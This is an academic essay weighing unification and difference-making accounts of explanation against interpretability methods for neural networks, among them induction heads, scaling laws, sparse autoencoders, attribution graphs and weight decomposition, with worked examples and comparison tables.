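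Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that his opponents left out Kitcher's account of explanation as unification, on which complexity does matter. He treats a run of a classifier for breast tissue images as an argument with the pixels and weights as premises. The argument pattern is stringent, because only numbers taken from the image can fill its blanks. But it yields conclusions only about breast tissue, and it needs a premise for every weight, of which a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Joining these premises with "and" would not be a legitimate way to reduce their number. Prasetya concludes that the classifier cannot provide unifying explanations unless somebody can derive its weights from a smaller set of principles. He thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

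In their reply, *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), Erasmus and Brunet argue that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation. On their reading of Kitcher, a derivation counts as an explanation if it belongs to any set of derivations that unifies our beliefs to some degree, and the best set gives us the most understanding.

This reading is too permissive. Kitcher required an explanation to belong to the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs, so that deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow would not count as explaining the height. That derivation also belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs, only less well, so on this reading it would count.

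Erasmus and Brunet also argue that we should look for unification in theories about networks rather than in explanations of single outputs. They find some unification in these theories already. Researchers train many different systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. ResNet-18 sorts images into over 1,000 categories. Decision trees, which are branching series of simple questions, can approximate many different networks.

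### A shared method is not a shared explanation

Activation patching works on almost any network, but this doesn't by itself give the networks a common explanation, just as using the same blood test for different illnesses doesn't give the illnesses one. Kitcher's argument patterns have premises and a conclusion, whereas "patch each component and see what changes" is an instruction for finding premises. Similarly, decision trees fitted to two networks may have no questions in common. A shared method would support unification only if its results recurred across networks, for example if patching kept finding the same few kinds of attention head.

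Gradient descent is a better example, because it also causes the weights to be what they are. Training repeats one rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Given the network's design, its random starting weights and the training examples in the order they were used, this rule yields every weight in the finished network. This single, stringent pattern covers a huge number of networks and seems to be just what Prasetya asked for.

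Deriving a network's outputs from its training data and training procedure takes too many steps to be a useful explanation, as does a full trace of the network's arithmetic. To derive the category of one mammogram, we would have to accept 41,479 other mammograms as premises and follow every step of training. A useful unifying explanation would have to derive what the network does from facts about its design and data in far fewer steps.

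### Why networks might be patchworks

Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), thinks that both sides wrongly expect one answer for all networks. Some networks use a simple structure that covers their whole task. Others are patchworks of local solutions, each good enough for some inputs but unconnected to the rest. Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks by default:

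- *Availability*: a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and many of these are patchworks. Networks can even memorise completely random labels, where there is no pattern to find.
- *Discoverability*: training works by small adjustments, which tend to reach local solutions first. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on texture or background instead of an object's shape.
- *Stability*: once the network gets every training example right, the basic training objective gives it no reason to reorganise.

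Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples between 0 and 4. Many networks are built from neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, and a simple network of this kind can only approximate a curve with straight pieces. If the pieces meet at whole numbers, their slopes are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The network gives 6.5 as the square of 2.5, close to the correct 6.25. But if the last piece continues past 4, the network gives 58 as the square of 10, rather than 100. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small network on a smooth landscape of hills and hollows, and the network likewise learned a surface made of flat facets.

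Freeborn accepts that straight pieces can still add up to a unified solution if they are organised in the right way. His "conditionality thesis" is that this generally requires something to counteract the three tendencies. He identifies two such conditions in the networks that learned modular addition. One was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps acting after the network gets every training example right. The other was a simple regularity in the task that the network could represent. He also cites a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which learned to represent the state of the board without being shown a board.

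The thesis fits these small networks well, but the stability argument is weaker for language models. A network can get every sum in its training data right, but no model predicts ordinary text perfectly, so training always has some error left to reduce. Developers also commonly use weight decay when they train language models. If these models are patchworks anyway, the weight decay must be too weak or the regularities in text too complicated. Freeborn gives no way to measure either before looking inside a model, so it is hard to say what would count against the thesis.

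### Induction heads

The best-known candidate for a general pattern in language models is the induction head, which continues repeated text by raising the probability of the token that followed the current token when it last appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form during a short window in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

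The window did not coincide with any scheduled change to the learning rate or weight decay, and the same change occurred when the researchers trained some of the small models on a different dataset. They also compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. Afterwards, the model was worse at predicting a token when the token before it had been followed by a different one earlier in the text, which is the kind of mistake an induction head would cause.

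Timing alone could mislead us in the same way as a barometer. The researchers therefore altered the networks' design to make induction heads easier to form, and the timing of the improvement shifted to match. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds evidence from ablation in a small transformer trained on a single task, finding the right label among those given earlier in its input. The loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. After that, cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads had helped directly earlier in training, so an explanation of the model's behaviour at that stage would have to mention different heads.

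Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied why induction heads form, using a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and their experiments showed that three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length (the amount of text the model reads at once), so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long. This is a short explanation of how a mechanism arises from a network's design and data, though so far only for a simplified network.

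Explanations based on induction heads meet Kitcher's criteria well, because one stringent pattern covers every kind of repeated text in many models. But continuing repeated text is a small part of what a language model does.

### Parts that serve several tasks

We could explain more with fewer patterns if models reused the same parts for different tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for such reuse by comparing the circuit for choosing a name such as "Mary" with the circuit for a task in which GPT-2 medium reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads.

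The model got 49.6% of the colour questions right. When the researchers adjusted four attention heads in the middle layers to make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This improvement is stronger evidence than the overlap, because it shows that the shared heads can solve the second task when researchers supply the missing steps.

However, the two tasks are more alike than they sound, since both require the model to pick one of a few items in the prompt and copy it. The 78% overlap in heads also needs a baseline. Mahale's circuits for the name task alone, found with different settings, typically shared only 4% of their edges. Heads overlap more easily than edges, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But before concluding that two tasks share a circuit, researchers should check how much the circuit for either task changes with the method used to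 find it.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models can also do arithmetic, and Freeborn contrasts them with networks trained only on modular addition. He relies on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin and colleagues traced language models' answers to a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to narrow numerical patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range.

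A few rules of this kind can together produce the right answer without any of them doing addition. Suppose that, for 27 + 64, one neuron favours every answer from 85 to 94 and another favours every answer ending in 1. Only 91 gets support from both. Freeborn thinks we should expect such rules when arithmetic is a marginal part of training, because rough rules are good enough and nothing pushes the model to replace them with a general method.

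*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives evidence for a more general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. The findings may be partly compatible, because the other paper may be describing individual neurons and this one the geometry they share. A neuron that favours answers ending in 1 repeats its response every ten numbers, as it would if it responded to positions on a circle with ten numbers to a turn.

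Even if the bag-of-heuristics account is right, counting neurons exaggerates the number of patterns. "Favour answers between these two numbers" is one pattern with two blanks, and many neurons could be instances of it. A handful of such patterns might cover most of the circuit. A researcher would still have to inspect each neuron to fill in the blanks, so the explanation would be less unified than a single rule for addition, but more so than a separate rule for each sum.

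### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two ways of producing the same behaviour in tiny networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

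The bred and trained networks drew almost identical pictures but were very different inside. Changing a single weight in a bred network that drew a skull could open and close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the trained network tended to distort the skull in ways that made no obvious sense. The researchers call this a fractured, entangled representation, and they suspect that large models have the same problem.

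This comparison shows that a perfect match in behaviour doesn't tell us whether a network has a unified structure, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. The trained network was given only one picture of a skull, so nothing in its training rewarded learning how skulls vary. The bred network descended from networks that had drawn many different pictures, and people had chosen which of them to keep. A large model trained on millions of varied pictures might learn about mouths because doing so reduces its errors.

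### The case for learning mechanics

Even if each finished network is untidy, the process that produces it might follow simple laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this process is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". It would start from the rule for updating the weights and predict aggregate facts, such as a network's average error. They cite five lines of evidence:

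- *Solvable cases*: the course of training can often be calculated exactly for simplified networks. Networks with no non-linear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
- *Limits*: networks become easier to analyse if we imagine them to be infinitely wide. Depending on how their outputs are scaled, their internal representations then either hardly change during training or adapt to the data.
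- *Empirical laws*: some aggregate quantities follow simple formulas.
- *Hyperparameters*: researchers can predict some effects of the settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate. With the right scaling rules, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also works well for a much wider one.
- *Universal phenomena*: networks with different designs and data often behave in similar ways.

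One of the empirical laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½λ*x*², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, the step lands on the other side of the valley at half the distance. If λ is 25, it lands on the other side one and a half times as far away, and each later step lands farther still. The boundary between shrinking and growing distances is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

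In experiments with three network designs, the maximum curvature of the loss rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stayed close to that value. Theorists can explain that it stops there because the weights' jumps from step to step start to grow, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions. But they have no quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises, except in simplified networks.

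This explanation of curvature meets both the difference-making and unification standards. Changing the learning rate changes where the curvature settles, and the same short derivation applies to different network designs. But curvature is only distantly related to anything a user would ask about a model's behaviour.

### Scaling laws as explanations

The most useful of the empirical laws are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss on new data to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Within a family of designs, the loss is roughly a power of each of these. In its simplest form, the law for the amount of data *D* is

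loss = *a* × *D*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *b* is 0.1, using ten times as much data multiplies the loss by about 0.79, whether one starts with a million examples or a billion.

A scaling law explains a network's loss in Woodward's sense, because engineers can change the amount of data and use the formula to predict the resulting loss. It also covers many networks with one pattern. But nobody has established why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, so in Friedman's terms the exponent is still a brute fact. Different theories attribute the power law to the number of dimensions in which the data vary, to how networks pack many features into few dimensions, or to power laws within the tasks themselves. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and design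 in realistic settings, though there has been recent progress. They compare empirical laws like this to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used before Newton explained them.

A scaling law also describes only the average loss, so it doesn't show which predictions improve. When induction heads form, for example, a model gets better at predicting some tokens and worse at others. We can't infer from a larger model's lower loss alone that it will be better at predicting "Anna" over "Tom".

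### Similar representations in different models

Separately trained networks also seem to represent things in similar ways, which may be another source of general explanations. Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same images and checking whether images that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Simon and colleagues review studies that found similarities between networks with different random starting weights, designs and training tasks. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent things more like vision models do as they get better at predicting text. One explanation is that all these networks learn the same structure in the world that their data describe.

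How far this convergence goes is unclear. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that it depends heavily on how one measures similarity, and Simon and colleagues list the choice of measure as an open problem. Different measures compare different things. For example, two networks might keep the same images close together but arrange the groups of images quite differently.

Even if two networks' representations were similar on every measure, the networks might not work in the same way. Clock and pizza networks, for example, both arrange numbers in circles but make different calculations and different mistakes. A researcher who finds that two models represent gender or number similarly still has to intervene on both to find out whether they use that information in the same way.

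### What laws about training can and cannot explain

Laws about training can explain why one kind of training had a different result from another. For example, the curvature settled at 20 rather than 40 because the learning rate was 0.1 rather than 0.05. In the simplified setting that Muşat and colleagues studied, induction heads took four times as long to appear in one network as in another because the first network's context was twice as long. Inspecting the finished networks alone would not reveal either explanation.

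General patterns are much less help in explaining why one model made a particular choice, such as "Anna" rather than "Tom". They also can't explain a difference between two networks that had the same design and data but different random starting weights, unless they take those weights into account. Theory can suggest why one representation is more common than another in the networks that combine shuffles, but not why a particular network learned the rarer one. Kitcher's example of the sex ratio has the same limit, since natural selection explains the ratio in a city but not why a particular couple had a girl.

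Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for features, circuits and algorithms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of models' abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say that learning mechanics is too low-level to deal with questions of meaning by itself, but that it could show when interpretability researchers are right to assume, for instance, that features correspond to directions in activation space. They think it could also explain how circuits form, a role they compare to that of the theory of evolution. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook also draw on biology. They think that studying AI systems piecemeal doesn't show how they work as a whole, so they want researchers to borrow biology's strategies for discovering how the parts of a system are organised.

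The comparison with physics is still mostly a forecast. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the objection that decades of work have not produced a theory of deep learning. They reply that its practical success is recent, that experiments are quick and cheap, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, but argue that theories of smaller pieces already help with tasks such as choosing learning rates. That is a good reason to continue the work, but it doesn't show that the same methods will ever explain why a model refuses one request and grants another.

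A mature theory of training might explain why a network with the mammogram classifier's design, trained on 41,479 images, agrees with experts about 90% of the time. A patient who wants to know why the classifier labelled her tissue as dense would still need an explanation of that particular network.

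## How feature dictionaries, attribution graphs and weight decompositions fare

Researchers compared two finished circuits and found that GPT-2 medium reuses attention heads. Several methods instead look for reusable parts from the start, such as a single part that represents women's names in every sentence. Such parts would unify many behaviours only if the model uses them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

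A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons make poor building blocks. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and describes every activation at one place in the model as a sum of a few of them. From an activation *h*, it computes how strongly each feature is present (*z*) and then a reconstruction (*ĥ*):

z = max(0, Wh + b)

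ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce this loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and λ sets how heavily the autoencoder is penalised for using many features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), and also 5 times (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

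The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns a value of 4.5 to a feature whose strength is 5. Newer versions avoid this. Top-k autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and have given the most accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such gains do not reliably make the features more useful for other tasks.

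Joshi and colleagues point out that a good label for a feature predicts when the feature will be active on new text, but this does not show what the feature does in the model. A label can also fit by coincidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". If every man in the test sentences is a doctor and every doctor is a man, the neuron could be responding to either. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but not if it responds to statements that the person is a man. Finding out which requires sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

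### When a good reconstruction loses the behaviour

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still miss what matters to the output. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.1), later layers don't use the first number, and a positive second number makes the model predict "Anna". The reconstruction (10, 0) has a squared error of 0.01 but loses that prediction, while (9, 0.1) has an error of 1 and keeps it. Researchers therefore also patch reconstructions into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen.

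Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, citing earlier work, that some features help to reconstruct a model's activations but have little effect on its performance. The strengths of these features are in effect free parameters, because a researcher could change them without changing what the explanation predicts.

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out whether it makes a difference. Besides the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking specificity: the intervention should have effects that match the feature's concept and no others.

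One way to steer a model's behaviour is to add a feature's direction to its activations. Steering can work well on some inputs and fail or have unwanted effects on others. Lee and colleagues also note that many proposed features affect several behaviours, and that several features can influence the same behaviour. They cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests using chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to web text. Such a feature makes a difference under the tested conditions, but researchers cannot yet rely on it elsewhere.

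### How many features there are

A feature dictionary applies to every input, while most circuits apply only to some. But the number of features depends on how large a dictionary the researcher trains. A small dictionary may have a single feature for "bank", which a larger one splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". That split is useful, but other splits only produce features for particular words. The researcher has therefore partly chosen the number of patterns, in Kitcher's sense, before looking at the network.

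A general feature can also develop exceptions. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Because training penalises active features, the "short" feature may take over part of the general feature's direction, leaving the general feature inactive on "short". Researchers call this absorption. Anyone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "short". Researchers can detect absorption by training a separate classifier for the first letter and looking for words that it classifies as starting with "s" but that do not activate the general feature.

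In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing dictionaries by description length instead of by the number of active features. They argue that rewarding only accuracy and sparsity leads to extremely large dictionaries. They treat an autoencoder as a way to send a compressed description of each activation, which must specify the active features and their strengths.

Suppose recording the strength of an active feature takes 8 bits. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, naming one takes about 10 bits, so describing an activation with 20 active features takes 20 × (10 + 8) = 360 bits. In a dictionary of a million features, naming one takes about 20 bits, so describing an activation with 15 active features takes 15 × (20 + 8) = 420 bits. The larger dictionary uses fewer features per activation but gives longer descriptions.

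Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", meaning that people can understand each feature separately. On images of handwritten digits, their criterion favoured features for line segments over features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the approach prevents unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and makes the explanation unique. The last claim seems too strong, because two different dictionaries of the same size could give equally short descriptions.

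### Whether the same features come back

If a dictionary lists the model's real parts, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features recur when only the random seed changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning and broad clusters of related features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific features vary a lot. Lee and colleagues cite some evidence that dictionaries for different models share concepts, but the details depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. A claim about one feature is therefore more convincing if the feature recurs when autoencoders are trained with different seeds and on different kinds of text.

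Dictionaries can differ because different sets of features can describe the same activation exactly, as two sets did for (3, 4). Such a description is provably unique if the feature directions are sufficiently close to perpendicular. Features in large language models probably don't meet this condition, because they are correlated. One remedy from 2026 fine-tunes the language model together with the autoencoder and forces the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features recoverable, but they belong to the altered model and so don't explain the original one.

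Another remedy uses pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which provably recover the concepts that vary across such pairs, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers face similar false findings and should routinely run their methods on networks that lack the mechanism they claim to have found.

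Sparse autoencoders do badly on this check. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues add that automatically generated labels can score highly on such features. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random network still gives the word "short" much the same starting activation each time, so a feature can respond to that word even though the network is untrained.

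*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 30 of 100 randomised networks score at least as well as the trained network, *p* is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the trained network's score is unremarkable. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

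The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes at every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores on 100 randomised copies of BERT. On identifying parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers scored better than those on the randomised copies.

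A third experiment, which gave a positive result, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token before the first layer) alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Keeping the embeddings but randomising all later layers lowered the figure to about 38% at the last layer. The trained model did slightly better than its embeddings, and by the final layers it clearly beat the randomised versions. So training added to the model's information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

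A high *p* value doesn't mean that a trained network lacks the information. BERT's early layers contain part-of-speech information, but so do randomised layers, because it is already in the embeddings. A low value can also mislead, because a test at the 5% level wrongly passes up to 5% of random networks, although the paper claims that full randomisation leaves no dead-salmon findings. Across twelve independent tests, one per layer, the chance of at least one false success is about 46%.

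Different controls also test different things. For instance, randomising one block of layers shows whether that block contributes anything, and partly trained checkpoints show when a result first appears. Many of these controls require no retraining.

Comparing a probe's results with those from a random network cannot show that the trained model uses the information the probe finds. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was very accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. Beating a random network also does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *Dead Salmons* points out that when a network has two identical routes to its answer, no simplicity rule that treats the routes alike can choose between the two circuits that each contain only one route. But intervening on each route separately can rule out both circuits in some networks.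 Suppose each route copies an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either route carries a 1. When the input is 0, setting the first route to 1 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit with only the second route predicts 0. Setting the second route to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only the first.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model gets from one particular prompt to its answer, which a list of active features does not show. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024.

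The graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and help to reconstruct the output of that layer's neurons and those of later layers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations, including how much each attention head attends to each token.
2. Build a substitute in which transcoder features replace the neurons. Keep the attention fixed at the recorded values, and add whatever the transcoders miss as error terms, so that the substitute gives the same output as the model on this prompt.
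3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them.
4. Remove features and connections that contribute little to the answer, then group and label similar features.
5. Suppress or replace a group in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature with a strength of 3 feeds into a later feature through a connection of weight 0.5, so it contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input. If other features contribute 0.5 and error terms contribute 1, the total input is 3, and the graph's features account for two thirds of it.

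In one of Anthropic's examples, the model outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the attribution graph passes through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step makes a difference.

The researchers said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They judged their own graphs on prompts they had chosen, so another team might get a different share.

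Keeping attention fixed seriously limits the method for some questions. In the sentence about Anna, the choice of name depends on why certain heads attend to "Anna" rather than "Tom". An original attribution graph holds this attention fixed, so it would show that information about Anna reached the end of the sentence but not why it was selected. Anthropic later extended the method to attribute attention to pairs of features.

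Separate graphs can share features because they all use the same dictionary. For example, features that helped Claude 3.5 Haiku add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in text where the sum was only implicit, such as when the model worked out the year of a journal volume. Unification requires this kind of reuse. But each connection in a graph describes a contribution on one prompt, and the same two features may interact differently when attention changes. A researcher can compare many graphs to find recurring paths, but has to check each path on new prompts before treating it as a general rule.

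### Decomposing the weights

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, which change with every input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun et al., 2025) divides up its fixed weights instead. The parts should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity).

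Consider a network that doubles one number and triples another. The table compares three ways to divide its weights.

| Parts | Do they add up to the weights? | Parts needed for the input (5, 0) | Is each part simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights as one part | Yes | 1 | No, it does two jobs |
| One part that doubles and one that triples | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Two parts that each contribute half of the doubling, and one that triples | Yes | 2 | Yes |

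Separate parts for doubling and tripling do best here. In a real network, making the parts simpler may mean that each input needs more of them, so researchers have to decide how much weight to give each requirement. The method makes this choice explicit and combines both standards in one procedure. Minimality concerns which parts make a difference on an input, while simplicity and reuse concern how economically a few parts explain many inputs.

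Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made the method more practical with stochastic parameter decomposition. It divides the weights into very simple pieces and trains a second network to estimate each piece's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training scales each piece by a random amount between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.2 might run at anything from 20% to 100% of its strength, and the network's output should hardly change. Because many pieces shrink at once, this test can reveal backups that ablating one piece at a time would miss. But if two pieces can each do the whole job, the procedure may rate either one as important, so the result can still be partly arbitrary.

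Both teams worked mainly with toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and Bushnaq's team described its models as only slightly larger and more complex than those the earlier method could handle. Later researchers extended the approach to GPT-2 small and found parts related to concepts such as golf and basketball, but this is far from a complete account of even that small model.

### The published grades

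Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four kinds of method by how well each takes account of various explanatory virtues: sparse autoencoders, circuits, compact proofs and clustering. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict what the model will do with the rest.

For causal mechanism, they gave clustering the lowest of three grades, sparse autoencoders the middle one, and circuits and compact proofs the highest. For unification, they gave clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits the lowest grade. For appealing to general laws, they gave compact proofs the middle grade and the other three methods the lowest. They considered compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of the virtues.

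Ayonrinde and Jaburi give sparse autoencoders the lowest grade on unification, which seems inconsistent with their own rubric. The rubric reserves that grade for methods that place no weight on a unified account, and gives the middle grade to methods with some potential for unification. They acknowledge elsewhere that autoencoders have some power to explain observations together, because one dictionary has to serve for all the activations in a layer, so the middle grade would fit better. Circuits are better candidates for the lowest grade, since researchers usually look for each one separately and get no credit for reusing parts.

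The grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's judgements of which qualities each method favours, so a high grade doesn't mean that a particular explanation is true. Circuit analysis is still meant to give causal explanations, but the later results on analytic choices and unrestricted maps show that many rival explanations can pass causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi didn't grade attribution graphs or weight decomposition, which are meant to combine causal tests with reusable parts. They observed that nobody knew how to extend compact proofs to much larger models. That is still true of guarantees about a whole language model, although researchers have since proved local guarantees for pretrained ones.

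The table below judges each method by what researchers have shown with it so far.

| Method | Difference-making | Unification | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Strong for one component and one contrast | Weak | Direct interventions, whose results depend on the replacement value and on backup components |
| Circuits | Moderate | Weak, with some reuse of attention heads | Ablation tests, and large disagreements between circuits found with different settings |
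| Causal abstraction | Strong only with a restricted map | Depends on the algorithm proposed | Swaps that also succeed on untrained networks when the map is unrestricted |
| Compact proofs | Strong for tiny networks | Strong within one task | Guarantees for networks that find a maximum or combine shuffles |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weak until someone intervenes on the feature | Moderate | One dictionary for all inputs, but features that vary with its size, the seed and the text, and that also appear in random networks |
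| Attribution graphs | Moderate, for single prompts | Moderate for features, weak for whole graphs | Interventions on selected examples, and Anthropic's own estimate of success on a quarter of prompts |
| Weight decomposition | Strong in toy models | Promising but little tested | Ablation during training, recovery of known mechanisms, and early work on GPT-2 small |
| Probes | None without an intervention | Weak | Accuracy that often falls close to that of randomised networks |
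| Steering | Moderate, but uneven across inputs | Weak | Changes in behaviour that may not carry over to other text |

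## Whether interpretability results should meet one standard or several

Outside tiny networks, none of these methods is strong on both difference-making and unification. Whether that is a problem depends on whether a good result needs both. An explanation can certainly have one without the other:

| | Covers many separate facts | Covers few facts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a difference under intervention | Induction heads, which continue many kinds of repeated text in many models | An attention head that changes "Tom" to "Anna" in one model when a researcher patches it |
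| No intervention shows a difference | The microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, at about 3 kelvin throughout space | A probe that picks out positive film reviews from the activations of an untrained network |

The radiation example comes from Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. One could use the radiation's temperature repeatedly to derive other facts, but it isn't clear what intervening on it would mean. They conclude that the regularity is pervasive but not explanatory. The probe comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier could still predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. The network had learned nothing, so the classifier cannot have found a mechanism for judging reviews.

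### Requiring a precise causal claim

Joshi and colleagues would hold every result to the standard of a causal claim. They want researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations fit their evidence equally well.

For the patched attention head, the quantity might be the average change in the logit difference over a stated set of sentences. The intervention replaces the head's activation with one from a sentence in which the two names have swapped roles. This evidence cannot show whether the head copies the name into the output or signals to a later head which name to copy, although path patching could. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet can be used to tell them apart.

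This approach is attractive mainly because it lets researchers predict where a result will fail. Suppose a model stores the sentiment of a text as *s* and its topic as *t*, and a method recovers the mixtures *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*. A linear classifier can still recover the sentiment exactly, because the average of the two mixtures is *s*. But if someone tries to steer the model by raising the first mixture by 2 and leaving the second alone, *s* and *t* both rise by 1, so the topic shifts too. Joshi and colleagues therefore suggest that different tasks need different guarantees. Classification works despite this kind of mixing, steering needs the directions for one concept kept separate from those for others, and editing a piece of knowledge may need every direction separately.

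A result can meet all of Joshi and colleagues' requirements and still baffle the reader, as a table of forty attention heads' effects might. They could fairly reply that they are setting a standard for claims, not for understanding. But we would then need some other way to decide which of the many true causal claims are worth having.

### Ranking what passes the causal test

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat causal validity as an entry requirement. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

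- It is about the network itself, and not, for example, about the procedure that picks a word from the network's scores.
- It refers to real entities inside the network.
- It follows a continuous causal chain, step by step, instead of citing a correlation or a general law.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

Explanations that meet these conditions are then compared on their virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, to being hard to vary, and to fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that weren't available when it was devised. They give unification less weight, but urge researchers to pursue it because current methods neglect it.

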